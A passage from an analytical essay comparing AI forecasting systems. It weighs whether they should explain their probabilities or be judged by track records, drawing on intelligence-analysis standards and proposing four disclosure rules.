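The remaining disagreements are harder to settle by checking facts. For example, Preseen gave a 27% probability that at least two American judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder by non-state attackers in 2027–2028, while Mantic gave 50% and FutureSearch 87%. A reader can compare the precedents behind the three forecasts but cannot look up which precedents are the right ones to use.

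### What the companies show

FutureSearch customers can publish a forecast as a web page with the full rationale and every source that the research agents read, according to *Published forecasts* in the company's documentation. The company removes some internal data, including the links between results and traces. FutureSearch calls the research behind its prediction-market forecasts "100% transparent" and invites users to read it all and decide whether they agree. For each market question, six agents research topics such as base rates and the cases for Yes and No. Three model runs then make forecasts, and the system reports the median.

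However, that transparency has limits. FutureSearch compares new forecasts with earlier ones on related questions, which can change the answer. A published page lists the public forecasts the system consulted, but never the customer's private ones. There are good reasons to protect a customer's data, but the omission means visitors may not know about a forecast that influenced the result.

The number itself can also be misleading. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the system keeps probabilities for ordinary yes-or-no questions between 3% and 97%. If the research supports 0.1%, a user sees 3%. This raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0008, but someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster would overestimate its probability thirtyfold. She would need the rationale, or at least a note about the limit, to discover the error. The limit may not apply everywhere or may be recent,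 since FutureSearch gave the military leader question 99% in July.

Preseen was still in a closed test in July 2026, when Astral Codex Ten described it. Bright Line Watch's collection lets anyone compare its rationales with Mantic's and FutureSearch's. Bright Line Watch also keeps resolved and annulled questions on the site, so readers can see both failures and successes.

### A rule for human analysts

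American intelligence agencies already have a duty to explain their forecasts. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in the version that took effect in January 2015, sets out nine standards for their reports. Among other things, analysts must:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
- explain how uncertain they are and why;
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgments;
- consider alternatives;
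- explain how their judgment differs from earlier ones.

The directive also says analysts should, where appropriate, name developments that would change their judgment. It assigns ranges to common expressions, so "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. It separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. If an AI forecaster gives only a probability, such as 7%, readers can't tell whether it came from hundreds of similar cases or from a guess.

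The standards grew out of intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. For instance, the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. If policymakers had known how much the claim depended on him, they could have asked whether anyone had confirmed his story.

The directive is a precedent for requiring reasons, but it is not evidence that the requirement makes forecasts more accurate. Intelligence reports also differ from AI forecasts in ways that affect the need for reasons. Officials often cannot look up the secret sources and rarely have scores for the analyst's earlier probabilities, but they can call the analyst in and question her. An AI forecaster can have hundreds of scored forecasts and use public sources, and it can produce text that appears to meet every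 standard with almost no effort. A list of 212 links would not meet the first standard, though, because it does not show which sources are reliable.

### The case for requiring reasons

Many decision makers find a bare probability hard to use. Suppose a state official learns that there is a 37% chance that at least two losing candidates around the country will refuse to concede. Even if she accepts that the forecaster has an excellent record, she cannot tell whether to prepare for lawsuits, threats against election workers or angry speeches.

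Sometimes a better question removes the need for an explanation. In an example from FutureSearch, buyers are deciding what to offer for a house in Melbourne. With a 90-day settlement, the system gives an offer of $566,000 a 48% chance of acceptance and one of $571,000 a 59% chance. If the buyers trust these figures, they can choose without knowing the reasons behind them. They should make the higher offer if the house is worth at least $593,000 to them. The official could likewise ask how much each precaution would reduce the chance of violence, but she would have to think of the precautions first, and reasons might help her do that.

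Some of the demand for reasons may come from distrust of the numbers. Someone who suspects that forecasters make up their probabilities may ask for reasons as proof that they did some work. AI rationales may not reassure her, because she may suspect that the system made those up too. She needs evidence that its earlier forecasts were accurate.

Probabilities without rationales are also useful for finding disagreements. Bright Line Watch sorted the 2025–2026 questions by the gap between the Metaculus crowd and the median AI forecast, which put the question about Lacore's candidacy at the top. Someone without time to read every rationale can use the probabilities to choose which ones to read.

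A stronger argument for reasons is that people can challenge them. FutureSearch's documentation describes a user who asked how many subscribers her company would have if it kept its price, but gave no information about the company. The system invented a typical company, disclosed this, and gave a range from 660 to 22,000 subscribers. After she added two sentences about current subscribers, cancellations and new customers, the range narrowed to between 1,900 and 2,480. If the system hadn't disclosed the invented company, she could have taken the first range as a forecast about her own.

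Harford points out that people also benefit from the process of forecasting. A planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think about possible futures, and research by Tetlock and others found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. These benefits are a reason for people to make their own forecasts, but not for an AI to explain its forecasts, because a user who reads a finished rationale misses most of the process.

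### The case for relying on a track record

Users can judge whether an AI forecaster is reliable by checking how its earlier forecasts turned out. This avoids the risk that fluent reasons will make them trust good and bad forecasts alike, and the forecaster gains nothing by writing well. The check also works whether or not the stated reasons match what determined the forecasts.

But a track record takes many questions to build. Suppose events a system gives an 80% chance happen only 70% of the time. A tester would need about 137 unrelated forecasts of 80% to have an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence at the usual 5% significance level. If a tenth of a bot's forecasts are near 80%, it would have to answer about 1,370 questions. A bot could do this in roughly six months by entering both Metaculus's seasonal tournaments and its two-week rounds of about 60 questions. The Federal Reserve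 has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so 137 forecasts about its interest rate decisions would take 17 years. A user who wanted such forecasts would therefore have to judge the system partly by its results on other subjects.

Track records also need interpretation. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 entrants in Metaculus's spring 2026 cup. That put it in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Rankings can change quickly too. Preseen's system came third in that cup. It was 40th in the summer cup when Astral Codex Ten reported on it in July, and Bright Line Watch listed it as eighth on August 19.

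A company can also make its record look better by choosing which forecasts to show. FutureSearch lists a 93% forecast that Anthropic would trade publicly before OpenAI, which came true in November 2026. Customers who publish forecasts can withdraw them with one click. There is no sign that the company hides its failures this way, but a seller could easily do so. Suppose a system gives each of 40 events an 80% chance and 28 of them happen. Removing five of the twelve failures would raise the success rate from 70% to 80% and make an overconfident system look perfectly calibrated.

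The largest gap is in types of questions that nobody has scored enough of. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Questions about cause and effect are even harder to score. If the Melbourne buyers offer $571,000, they will never learn whether the seller would have accepted $566,000. The institute is trying to address this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. That would provide a track record on causal questions, but only for events in the game.

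Requiring rationales could distort the market for forecasts. People tend to favor long rationales, so a client comparing vendors might prefer Preseen's, at 1,513 words, to Mantic's, at 220, regardless of which system was more accurate. The client would have to choose long before the final results for 2027–2028 are known, at the end of 2028. Reading all of Preseen's rationales for that period would take about four hours, and Mantic's about 35 minutes. If clients reward length, other companies may pad their rationales.

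### Four possible rules

People who agree that reasons can be useful may still disagree about who should receive them. The table compares four rules that a platform, a client or a government could adopt.

| Rule | What must be true for it to work | Frequent questions | One-off and long-range questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to explain | Users can see complete scores on comparable questions | Scores accumulate within months | Few or no relevant scores exist |
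| A stored record for auditors | The record is complete and someone examines it | Auditors can compare reasons with many outcomes | Auditors can find factual and logical errors, but cannot yet score the forecast |
| Sources and conditions that would change the forecast | The conditions predict how the forecast will move, and someone checks them | News soon tests the conditions | Intermediate events can test them before the outcome |
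| A full narrative for every user | Reading it helps users judge forecasts or make plans | It adds less when good scores are available | Users have the greatest need and researchers the least evidence |

Under the first rule, companies could still offer rationales, as FutureSearch does, and clients could pay for them. But a company with poor rationales could keep them private and advertise selected successes. The rule therefore works best when someone independent, such as a tournament organizer, collects every forecast in advance. Past scores are also only a rough guide to a system's accuracy if the developer has since replaced its underlying model or search tools.

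A stored record would solve the problem of missing failures if the company could not alter it. For each forecast, the record would contain the exact question, the time, the probability, the model version, the documents the system read and the reasoning it wrote. Auditors would need copies of the documents as well as links, because web pages change. They would also need access to the old model to test what influenced the forecast. Keeping the record private would protect trade secrets and avoid exposing users to persuasive text.

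Auditors can find errors that individual users would almost never notice. If a system ignores the stated assumption in 2% of its conditional forecasts, someone who reads one rationale has a 2% chance of seeing the error, while an auditor who reads 149 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But an audit months later comes too late for a user who has to decide today, and it helps later users only if the company corrects the system or publishes the findings. For a forecast about 2040, the main value of a written record may be that people in 2040 can determine exactly what the system predicted.

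The third rule would give users less text but more that they could check. For the military leader question, a forecaster would cite Lacore's filing and the date she left active duty, and add that its probability would fall sharply if Metaculus decided that her candidacy did not count. The list of sources would have to include market prices. Good Judgment quotes an AI system that wrote, in its rationale for the April 2026 Federal Reserve meeting, that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The rule would also have to make forecasters disclose at least the existence of any private forecasts that influenced their answers.

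Not every user would have to check the sources, because once someone had found the error in the crowd's forecast about military leaders, Metaculus could resolve the question for everybody. This depends on someone having the time and knowledge to check them, which is more likely for a public question about American democracy than for a private one about one company's subscribers.

Stating the conditions that would change a forecast could make forecasts about the distant future easier to test. Suppose a system gives a 7% chance that colds will be half as common by 2040. It could also give a 10% chance of a successful large vaccine trial by 2032, and state that the 7% would rise to 40% if that happened and fall to about 3% if it didn't. In 2032, users could check whether the trial had succeeded and whether the forecast had changed as stated. Over many questions, they could also score the predictions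 about these intermediate events. But a system could predict vaccine trials well and still be wrong about how many people would take the vaccine.

The fourth rule is the most demanding, because it gives the full argument to people who may be unable to check it. The experiments on explanations do not settle whether this would help them tell good forecasts from bad ones. Neither does Bright Line Watch's experience, because its researchers had written the questions, knew the resolution criteria and could take a disputed case to Metaculus. A member of the public who read that Preseen gave 98% because a state had already lost its law might simply have believed it.

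A user who wants help with planning has a better reason to ask for the full narrative. The official preparing for disputed elections could use a list of ways a dispute might develop even if the 37% were somewhat wrong. A company could offer the narrative on request, without showing it to users who asked only for a probability.
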